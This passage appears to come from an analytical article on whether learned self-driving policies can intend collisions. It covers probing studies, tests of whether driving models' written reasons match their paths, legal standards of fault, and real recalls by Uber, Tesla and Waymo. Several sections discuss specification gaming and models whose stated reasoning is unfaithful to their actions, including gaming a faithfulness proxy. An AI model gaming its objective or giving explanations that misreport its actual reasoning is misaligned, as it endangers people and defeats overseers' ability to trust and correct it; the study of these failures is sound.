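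The views are easier to reconcile on injury. If injuries never affected the training or the policy's behaviour, the policy could intend to injure only on the derived view, and only if its designers or users wanted injuries. The functionalist approach is more useful for stopping such a car, because it identifies the scenes in which the car is dangerous. It is less useful for establishing what the engineers had in mind, which matters for their liability.

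### Evidence from inside driving models

Researchers can now look for some of these concepts directly. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's internal activity could be used to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect a particular fact from that activity, on policies trained to imitate drivers, policies trained by reinforcement learning, and a model that predicts traffic.

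Until about one second (ten steps) before a simulated collision, the imitation policies showed only a weak and diffuse signal of the vehicle they were about to hit. The reinforcement-learning policies showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer collisions to study. A policy can't choose a path in order to hit something it doesn't represent, so these crashes look like accidents. A policy that steered at other vehicles would presumably have to represent them sooner, so the timing of the signal could help distinguish deliberate collisions from accidents. But a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

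The researchers also altered the networks' internal predictions of where another vehicle would go, which is the sort of edit the causal test needs. This changed the car's plan, as read by another probe, in roughly six cases in ten (36 of 59 for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for the traffic model). All of these experiments involved vehicles, so they don't show whether the policies represent pedestrians.

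Gagvani and colleagues tested how their planner responds to pedestrians. They separated its internal activity into 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at once. They then edited real camera images to add pedestrians or stop signs, or to turn green lights red, while keeping the planner's other inputs the same. They also manually turned up each of the features that responded most, to see whether the planner then planned more braking.

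The direction of a feature's effect on braking matched its response to the edited image in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation was only 0.172, so the response explained about 3 per cent of the variation in the effect. Some features had much clearer effects, and turning up one of them increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. A feature that responds to an added pedestrian and causes braking still isn't necessarily a concept of a pedestrian, since it could be a general signal to stop.

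The route instruction accounted for 26.1 per cent of the variation in the planner's features, and the car's recent motion for 24.0 per cent. The image accounted for 14.3 per cent directly and another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. The planner uses the camera image, but much of its internal activity depends on its route instruction and how the car was already moving.

Motzkus and Bernhard used a similar method to find features linked to mistakes. When they suppressed some of these features, the planners got better at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. This shows that the features influenced the choice of path. An engineer who found a harmful aim in such a planner might be able to weaken it in the same way.

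### Driving models that state their reasons

Some newer driving models write out their reasons before they choose a path, and those reasons might be evidence of what the models intend. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons affect the driving by changing what four models had written. For example, it replaced a decision to stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk with a statement that the way was clear and the car should keep its speed.

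Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

effect of meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after paraphrasing

If reversing a decision moved the path by 0.5 metres and paraphrasing it moved the path by 0.4 metres, the change in meaning would account for only 0.1 metres. In the experiments, changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking out the cameras. The experiments also tested whether erasing objects that the models had named in their reasons, such as a stopped truck, would change both the reasons and the path. Overall, the stated reasons were only weakly connected to the driving.

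*CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models contradictory reasons in the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The models produced nearly identical paths whichever reason they were given, as long as they had either camera images or a record of their recent motion. The reasons had no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5 in any condition, and they had a small effect on OpenREAD only without the images.

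A driving model that explains its actions in text can write that it is yielding to a pedestrian and choose a path that doesn't yield. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, gives a likely explanation. Some models produce the text and the path separately from the same visual information. Others can use the text to choose the path, but going straight from image to path is easier to learn, so training favours that. Because the text may not affect the path, a model's written statement that it meant to hit someone would be weak evidence of intent.

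*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its path. The paper compares two versions of Alpamayo, one with additional reinforcement learning, on 200 samples. The additional training often improved the predicted path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

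They then trained a model to check whether the scene, the written description, the justification, the stated manoeuvre and the path were consistent with one another, and used its output as a reward. The resulting policy scored 4 per cent higher on their measure of faithfulness than one trained with a leading method, and 18 per cent higher than one trained on path errors alone. In edited images of rare situations, it was also 1.6 times as responsive to the edits as a leading policy.

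Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't guarantee it, because a model can write a consistent account while choosing its path in some other way. Consistency is also a proxy metric, and a policy could score well on it by learning to describe its driving accurately without driving for the reasons it gives.

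## Purpose, knowledge and recklessness in law

Criminal law grades many harms by the state of mind of the person who caused them. A court can't convict a car, because a car isn't a legal person, but it may have to judge the people who built one. We can also use the legal categories to help sort the crosswalk cars if we imagine, for each car, a human driver with the same options and estimates who chooses for the same reasons.

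### Four levels of fault

Many American states have adapted the *Model Penal Code*, which has four levels of fault. People cause a result *purposely* if causing it is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

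The driver who saves six seconds isn't trying to cause the collision, and a 2 per cent chance is far from practical certainty. But this driver knows about the risk and takes it to save about three cents' worth of time, so a jury would probably find recklessness. A risk can be substantial without being likely. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) points out that a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone is very different from a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window. The wiper driver takes the same risk as the driver in a hurry but gains nothing by it, which is even harder to justify.

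The contact counter hits people purposely, because collisions are its end. The clear-path driver also hits people purposely, because the law treats a chosen means like an end. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever he hoped to achieve.

This finding applies to the clear-path driver even if most pedestrians jump aside, just as an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. It also applies if the driver aims only when somebody is in the lane. Under the Code, a conditional purpose is still a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Ashton describes a case in which the US Supreme Court rejected a carjacker's argument that he had no intention to kill because he would have shot the people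 in the car only if they had refused to hand over the keys.

| Driver | Chance of a collision | Likely level of fault for the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Wiper minutes | 0.02 | recklessness |
| Seconds saved | 0.02 | recklessness |
| Seconds saved, slow pedestrian in the lane | 0.56 | recklessness |
| Chance that the path clears | 0.30 | purpose |
| Bumper contacts | 0.30 | purpose |

The driver who rushes at a slow pedestrian is nearly twice as likely to hit someone as the clear-path driver at the original crosswalk, but has the lower level of fault because even a 0.56 chance of a collision isn't practical certainty.

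### Virtual certainty in English law

In England and Wales, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious harm. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) lists causing death by dangerous or careless driving as separate offences. Senior judges spent much of the last century deciding when someone who foresees a death also intends it.

In 1960 the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered the case of a driver who had sped away from the police with a constable clinging to the car. The constable fell in front of another car and died. The judges treated the driver as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that rule in 1967, so juries now have to decide what the defendant actually had in mind.

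The courts still needed to decide how likely death must have seemed to the defendant. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman set fire to a rival's house and killed two children. The House of Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two, but each judge in the majority gave a different test. One required only that she had realised there was a serious risk.

In *R v Moloney* (1985), the House of Lords narrowed the law on intention. A soldier had shot his stepfather during a drunken contest over who could load a shotgun faster, and the trial judge had told the jury that people intend whatever they foresee as probable. Lord Bridge said that the probability must be "little short of overwhelming", and that even then foresight is only evidence of intention. He gave the example of a man who boards a plane to Manchester to escape his pursuers, and who intends to go there even if it is the last place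 he wants to be.

Lord Bridge also asked whether a driver should be guilty of murder for killing an oncoming cyclist while overtaking in a narrow lane, having recognised a serious risk of hitting the cyclist. He clearly thought not. The driver who saves six seconds at the crosswalk is in much the same position.

The Court of Appeal settled on the phrase "virtual certainty" in *Nedrick* (1986), where a man had poured paraffin through a front door and a child died in the fire. The House of Lords confirmed the phrase in *R v Woollin* (1998), where a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge had told the jury that they could find an intention to injure if the father had appreciated a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter because "substantial risk" blurred the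 line between intention and recklessness.

Under the *Woollin* direction, jurors may find the necessary intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this. The judges also changed "infer" in the earlier direction to "find".

Lawyers still disagree about whether jurors *must* find intention once they are sure that a result was virtually certain and that the defendant knew it was. Lord Steyn wrote in *Woollin* that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". The Court of Appeal later considered the case of a man who couldn't swim and drowned after being thrown off a bridge. According to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the court held that *Woollin* had not made this a rule of law. On that view,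 foresight of a virtual certainty is very strong evidence of intention, but the jury decides whether there was intention.

The driver who saves six seconds is therefore not a murderer under English law, but could be convicted of manslaughter or a driving offence. The clear-path driver is a harder case because this driver intends a collision. Murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure, so the closeness problem arises again.

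Oblique intention offers a way round this problem. Suppose a driver who aims at a pedestrian has a 0.30 chance of hitting him, and 99 in 100 collisions at that speed cause serious injury. The chance that aiming leads to serious injury is only 0.30 × 0.99 = 0.297, which is far from virtually certain. If the driver does hit the pedestrian, the chance is 0.99. A 1993 Law Commission draft, which Ashton quotes, applies the test to this second figure, because it counts a side effect as intended when the defendant knows that it would ordinarily happen if he achieved his purpose.

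Ashton illustrates the difference with a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomb will probably fail, so the passengers' deaths aren't certain, but they are certain if his plan works. It would be strange to acquit him of intending the deaths because the bomb was unreliable. By the same reasoning, the clear-path driver intends serious injury at a speed where nearly every impact causes it, but not at 0.2 metres per second. This dependence on speed makes more sense here than as an account of the driver's aims, where it looked arbitrary, because the driver's foresight changes with the speed.

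The Law Commission has provisionally proposed dividing murder into two degrees. Killing with an intention to kill would be first-degree murder, and killing with an intention to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder, which would not carry the mandatory life sentence. The clear-path driver who foresaw serious injury but not death would be guilty of second-degree murder.

### Near-certainty across a fleet

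When a company releases a driving policy, its cars make many crossings. If each carries an independent 0.02 risk of a collision, the chance that 1,000 crossings pass without one is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The company can be practically certain that its cars will hit somebody, even though it can't be certain about any particular crossing. Ashton briefly mentions this difficulty, noting that automation can turn a tiny chance of harm into a large one through repetition.

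| Risk per crossing | Crossings | Expected collisions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.999999998 |
| 0.000001 | 10 million | 10 | 0.99995 |

There is a good case for calling this knowledge. The engineers release the policy once, rather than deciding at each crossing whether to yield, and all the collisions follow from that release. Under the Model Penal Code, "conduct" can include a series of acts "where relevant", and the definition of knowledge doesn't mention a particular victim. A man who bombs a plane, for example, knows that he will kill people even if he doesn't know who is on board.

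However, a homicide charge concerns the death of a particular person, and the risk to that person was 2 per cent. A court can't determine from the words "where relevant" whether to add together the risks from a thousand crossings. In each of the English murder cases from 1960 to *Woollin*, the defendant endangered particular people on a single occasion, so the cases offer little guidance on victims whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

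The argument also applies to too many cases. The fleet in the last row of the table is 20,000 times safer per crossing, but its makers can still be practically certain of a collision, as can any large carmaker, railway or ambulance service. If that certainty were enough for knowledge, a company could go from recklessness to knowledge just by selling more cars. It could go back to recklessness by dividing its fleet among 20 separate firms with 50 crossings each. Each firm would have a 0.64 chance of a collision, and pedestrians would be no safer.

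Recklessness is a better standard for fleets than knowledge because it depends partly on whether the risk was justified. The ambulance service has a strong justification, while the car that saves six seconds has almost none. The number of crossings still matters, since a risk that adds up to 20 expected collisions is clearly substantial, but the standard still distinguishes a careful fleet from a careless one.

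The arithmetic also assumes that the company is sure of the risk. If its engineers don't trust their simulator, and think the true figure is equally likely to be 0.04 or zero, the average is still 0.02, but the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 crossings is only about one half. Near-certainty across a fleet therefore requires good evidence about the risk as well as many crossings. Logs from real roads can supply that evidence.

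### Ashton's requirements for a definition

Lawyers developed these categories for people. Ashton lists twelve requirements that a definition of intention should meet for courts and programmers to apply it to software.

| Requirement | What it means at the crosswalk |
|---|---|
| Awareness | A car can't intend to hit someone it could never detect. |
| Free choice | A car sliding on ice with no options left doesn't intend where it slides. |
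| Performance | A possible plan to aim isn't an intention until the car acts. |
| Causal link | The collision has to result from the car's action. |
| Foresight | A freak accident doesn't count. |
| Direct intention doesn't require likelihood | Aiming counts at 0.30 and would count at 0.01. |
| Means count as well as ends | The clear-path car intends the collision. |
| Side effects can count | A car in a hurry can obliquely intend a collision that is almost certain. |
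| Commitment | An intention about the future requires a commitment to act, such as a fixed policy. |
| Subjective judgement | The car's own estimates matter, even if they are wrong. |
| Timing | The intention must exist when the car acts. |
| Success isn't required | A car that aims and misses still intended to hit. |

The causal test meets several of these requirements, but Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only direct intention. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) shows the same gap in the earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and proposes an addition to fill it. An investigator could first use the causal test to find what a car was trying to achieve, and then check whether, according to the car's own model, a collision was almost certain if the car achieved it.

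Suppose the car that saves seconds drives into a tunnel so narrow that it will hit a pedestrian there with probability 0.995, and the impact won't save it any time. The car doesn't intend the collision under the causal test, but it does under Ashton's definition of oblique intention. At the original crosswalk, where the chance of a collision is 0.02, the car doesn't intend one under either definition.

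Ashton's definition of *direct* intention is less convincing. It requires an aim, but the agent has an implicit aim if another option was less likely to cause the result. Yielding is less likely to cause a collision than proceeding. Read literally, the definition therefore implies that the car in a hurry directly intends to hit people, even though the risk is only 2 per cent. Ashton defends the clause on implicit aims by pointing out that courts infer aims from actions, as when somebody points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. That inference is reasonable because a shot at the head is very likely to injure. Without some requirement that the result be very likely, the clause treats nearly every avoidable risk as an intention, which is the mistake that the House of Lords corrected in *Woollin*.

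### Crimes committed through a machine

A company that builds a car in order to hit people is clearly as guilty as if it had used a hammer, because the car is its tool. The doctrine of *innocent agency* applies the same principle to someone who tricks an unsuspecting person into committing a crime.

If a car learns to do harm that nobody asked for, it may cause a death for which nobody is criminally responsible. Ashton borrows the term "hard AI crime" from the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch for a harmful act that software learned by itself and that would be a crime if a person did it with the necessary state of mind. People who help or encourage a human criminal can be liable as accessories, but only if that person commits a crime. Software can't commit a crime, so its owner can't be liable as its accessory.

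Ashton hopes that a definition of intention for software would narrow this gap. If anyone could test whether a car intended collisions, its maker would find it harder to claim ignorance. Courts sometimes treat *wilful blindness*, a deliberate refusal to find out, as equivalent to knowledge. Under a related rule in the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't.

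In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, the court looked at what a programmer had known when he wrote a trading program, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had left the program with no market data, so it fell back on a price the programmer had set nine months earlier and traded at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the court rejected its argument that they rested on a mistake the other side knew about.

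This approach is harder to apply to a learned driving policy, because no engineer wrote the rule that led to the collision. It also depends on the date, because an engineer who had no reason to suspect a metric in January may have seen strong evidence against it by June, and every software update in between is a new decision.

Requiring the car itself to foresee the harm would create another loophole. Ashton (2020), in *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, imagines delivery drones crossing a small city where deliberately flying close to a new skyscraper is an offence. A drone whose score ignores the skyscraper may pass close to it on the shortest route. Ashton counts this as oblique intention, because the offence is an almost certain result of the route. But he warns that software with no model of the world might never intend anything under a subjective test, which could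 protect its owners from prosecution. He identifies an objective standard as the alternative.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue for the objective standard. They argue that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so laws that depend on intention could leave the harm these programs cause unpunished. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions when a law requires intention. Where a law requires a guilty state of mind from a person or company using AI, they propose that courts instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and ran the program acted reasonably.

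Ayres and Balkin apply this mainly to defamation and copyright, but it extends easily to cars. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have released the clear-path car, without having to decide whether the car has aims. Replacing a human driver with software wouldn't reduce the care the company owes pedestrians.

The presumption resembles the 1960 rule that Parliament abolished, under which a driver was presumed to intend whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Ayres and Balkin defend the new presumption by arguing that the law considers people's mental states partly to protect their freedom, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may avoid doing useful things, whereas software has no such freedom to protect. This argument is persuasive when the penalty is damages or a recall, but much less so when a prosecutor wants to use a car's presumed intention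 to convict an engineer of murder, because the engineer does have that freedom.

Another objection is that some acts are wrong only because of the intention behind them. *Spoofing*, for example, means placing orders on a market while intending to cancel them, in order to mislead other traders. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that laws against such acts become unenforceable if courts refuse to look for intention in software. Ayres and Balkin could answer that their presumption supplies the missing intention, but it might then also apply to every trader whose program cancels orders for ordinary reasons. This problem affects pedestrian collisions less, because hitting someone is harmful whatever the intention.

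A purely objective standard could still leave a regulator without information it needs. When a slow pedestrian is in the lane, the car in a hurry is almost as dangerous as the contact counter, but the two need different repairs. A reasonable company would want to know which one it had built. An objective standard can therefore treat testing for intention as part of reasonable care, without making liability depend on the results.

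*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) disputes the premise that the law should not attribute intentions to AI. It cites experiments in which AI agents persist with goals and develop strategies, and it proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. It is about agents that work on computers, but a car that refused to proceed illegally at an occupied crosswalk would avoid most of the difficulties discussed here.

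Ashton thinks it may be harder to stop software from being reckless than to stop it from intending harm, because recklessness depends on an outside standard that can change. The programmer also has to rank harms by severity to decide how much risk of each is acceptable. Abbott has argued that if courts hold people and self-driving cars to the same standard, and the cars keep improving, ordinary human driving errors will eventually count as negligence.

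### Engineers who have seen the logs

Suppose engineers chose a metric in good faith and later see in their logs that it rises with collisions. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the metric causes harm. In the wiper example, rain increases both wiper use and collisions, so dropping the metric would not prevent any collisions. But the engineers can no longer say that the possibility of harm never occurred to them. If they could easily find out whether the metric causes harm and decide not to, a prosecutor could argue that they were wilfully blind.

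If they run the test, learn that the car's manoeuvres cause the collisions, and keep the metric anyway, they are consciously disregarding a known risk. The main dispute will then be about whether taking that risk was justified. For the car that saves seconds, it would be very hard to justify. Over 1,000 crossings the car saves 6,000 seconds and hits 20 people, so it saves five minutes for each person struck, worth $1.67 at $20 an hour.

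Keeping the clear-path metric could be worse. Suppose the engineers chose it to stop their cars from freezing and didn't intend any collisions. They then learn that the car clears its path in 650 of 1,000 encounters instead of 500, and that all of the extra 150 come from hitting people. If they keep the metric for the sake of those 150 clear paths, they now intend the collisions as a means to their own end, even if they regret them. If they keep it only because retraining is expensive, they are reckless, since the collisions don't help them avoid that cost.

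| What the engineers know | Why they keep the metric | Likely level of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though a reasonable check would have shown the danger | good faith | negligence |
| A correlation that they choose not to investigate | to avoid finding out | recklessness, perhaps knowledge |
| Driving on saves time and causes collisions | the time saved | recklessness |
| Collisions are what clear the path | the extra clear paths | purpose |
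| Collisions are what clear the path | the cost of retraining | recklessness |

In a large company, one team may study the logs while another chooses the metric, so no single person knows enough to be at fault. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes tracing responsibility through a network of people, companies and AI agents, in which the AI agents can never be liable. It cites an American case, *Bank of New England*, in which the court combined what different employees knew and attributed that knowledge to the company. Under that approach, a company could know that its metric causes collisions even if no employee had put the facts together. Employees' purposes are harder to combine, because a purpose is somebody's reason for acting, and two people who each lack that reason don't have it jointly.

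### Product liability and rules for self-driving cars

An injured pedestrian who wants compensation usually doesn't have to prove purpose, knowledge or recklessness. In American law, a product can be defective because of its design, and courts commonly compare the design's risks with its benefits and with safer alternatives. For the car that saves seconds, one safer alternative is a penalty of more than 300 seconds per collision, which would make the car yield and add six seconds to each crossing.

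Intention still matters in civil cases, because it can justify punitive damages, and it has a broader meaning there. Ayres and Balkin quote the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which treats someone who knows that a result is "substantially certain" as having desired it. A lawyer for the pedestrian could use the fleet argument here, and the company could again reply that every large carmaker is certain that its cars will injure some people.

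Responsibility for self-driving cars in the United States is split between the federal road safety agency, which sets vehicle standards and can order recalls, and the states, which make most of the rules about driving and injury claims. From July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 lets police send a manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

German law makes the registered keeper of a vehicle liable for injuries without proof of fault. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act also requires autonomous cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. A car that takes a 2 per cent chance of hitting someone to save six seconds would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also allows courts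 to presume a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, which could include driving logs.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving car behaves. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The Act requires safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, whatever the cars' software optimises. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

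The Act also creates offences for companies that give regulators false safety information or withhold information they must provide, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A company that hid logs that linked its metric to collisions could face prosecution even if neither its engineers nor its cars intended to hit anyone.

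## Specification gaming in cars on public roads

Some failures of real driving software resemble the crosswalk examples, and American agencies publish the details. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define specification gaming as an action that scores highly but that the developers or users didn't intend. Other failures can look the same to a bystander. The car may misread the scene, its engineers may have chosen the dangerous behaviour on purpose, or its supervisors may make a mistake.

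Much of the evidence comes from recall reports, which manufacturers write and file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. A typical report explains the fault in a paragraph or two, in much less detail than a crash investigation, and doesn't give the scores of the options the software rejected.

### A one-second delay in Tempe

In March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it did not use her earlier positions to predict her path,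 so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It identified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, although the car did not alert them. After the pause, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision without exceeding a deceleration of 7 m/s² or increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

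At 20 metres a second (45 mph), the car would have been about 24 metres from the woman when it detected the danger.

| Braking over the last 24 metres | Speed on reaching her |
|---|---|
| None | 20 m/s |
| At once, within both of Uber's limits | about 16 m/s |
| At once at 7 m/s², reached instantly | about 8 m/s |
| At once at the car's full capacity, about 9 m/s² | stops after about 22 metres |

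The car travelled 20 of the 24 metres during the pause. But removing the pause wouldn't have reduced the impact speed much unless Uber had also relaxed its limits on braking. Recognising her earlier would have helped most. She was over 100 metres away when the sensors first detected her, and braking at about 2 m/s² from there would have been enough to stop in time.

Uber wanted a smooth ride with few false alarms, and the pause it used to prevent needless braking also delayed braking when the car needed to stop. The collision was a side effect, as it is for the car that saves seconds at crosswalks. But this wasn't specification gaming, because the engineers had chosen the pause and the software carried it out as written.

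Perception and supervision failed too. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely checked its recordings of operators. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's path history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision. It also turned Volvo's braking system back on, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

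### Tesla's rolling stops

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their Full Self-Driving (Beta) software could drive through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla had introduced this "rolling stop" deliberately in October 2020. The driver had to enable it, and the car used it only when visibility was good, every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby.

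Tesla didn't explain in the report why it wanted the feature, but saving time is an obvious possibility. The main danger is to people the car fails to detect, because a full stop would give its sensors more time to detect them. A collision would again be a side effect. Tesla's software was more careful than the crosswalk car that saves seconds, because it cancelled the rolling stop whenever it detected somebody.

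This wasn't specification gaming either, because the cars did what Tesla wanted. The company knew of no collisions, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla disabled the feature in a software update. A year later it recalled 362,758 cars, and Fortune (2023) lists incomplete stops among the examples in the recall notice. We don't know why those cars failed to stop completely, so we can't tell whether Tesla chose that behaviour deliberately too.

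### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it while its signals were still on.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of its way.

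This is the closest case here to specification gaming. Keeping out of a bus's way is usually considerate, for example when the bus is trying to pull out, but it is dangerous when the bus has stopped so that children can cross the road. The cars followed the priority they had, and Waymo didn't want the result. A collision wouldn't have helped a car get out of the way, so by the causal test the cars intended to make room for the bus and didn't intend to hit anyone.

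The failure could also have been a prediction error. A bus with its stop arm out is normally waiting for children, so the software was probably wrong to conclude that the car was blocking it. Earlier versions had the same priority without causing this behaviour, which supports this explanation. However, Waymo's repair changed the priorities so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outranked staying stopped. Both faults seem to have been necessary, because the car would have stayed stopped with better priorities despite the false prediction, and better predictions had kept the bad priorities from causing this behaviour until August.

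Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the update. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles passed the same bus. This violation looked like the earlier ones from the street, but it resulted from a mistake in human supervision.

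NHTSA is now reviewing whether the November update worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

### Closed lanes and floodwater

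In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs without recognising them, which was a fault of perception. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and the cause is less clear. If they were avoiding something else on the freeway, they drove towards road workers because of a priority meant to improve safety, and the danger to the workers was a side effect.

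A track test could help to show whether the fault lay in the cars' recognition of closures or in their priorities. Waymo could put the same cones beside a car with no other hazard nearby. If the car stayed out of the closed lane, its priorities would be the likely fault, but if it drove in, it would have failed to recognise the closure. Waymo instead changed both the recognition and the priorities, and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. That was sensible if the aim was to fix the cars quickly, but it doesn't show which fault caused the incidents.

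*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 vehicles in its fleet. It issued another recall of the fleet the same day because cars didn't always stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

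In April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives no cause. The car might have misjudged the depth, put too much weight on making progress, or lacked a suitable rule for stopping on a fast road. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drove if fast roads were likely to flood.

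| Case | Quantity favoured | Closest crosswalk version | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | few false alarms | seconds saved | perception, design and supervision |
| Tesla rolling stops | perhaps time | seconds saved | deliberate design |
| Waymo school buses, autumn 2025 | keeping out of the bus's way | seconds saved | priorities and prediction; closest to gaming |
| Waymo school bus, January 2026 | none known | none | supervision |
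| Waymo closures, Phoenix | none known | none | perception |
| Waymo closures, San Francisco | perhaps avoiding other hazards | seconds saved, if so | unclear |
| Waymo floodwater | unknown | unknown | unclear |

There is no evidence in any of these cases that hitting somebody would have raised the software's score, the way it does for the clear-path car and the contact counter.

### How real roads differ from simulators

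Serious collisions are so rare on real roads, unlike in a simulator, that a dangerous software change may not cause one for a long time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimate that human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. At 30 mph, a self-driving car would need to drive more than 30 million miles to provide evidence that it is as safe as a person, and about 30 billion miles to show that it is a thousand times safer.

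When NHTSA opened its first investigation of the school-bus incidents in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, they would take 15 weeks to drive 30 million miles and nearly 290 years to drive 30 billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the count would also have to restart whenever engineers changed the planning software.

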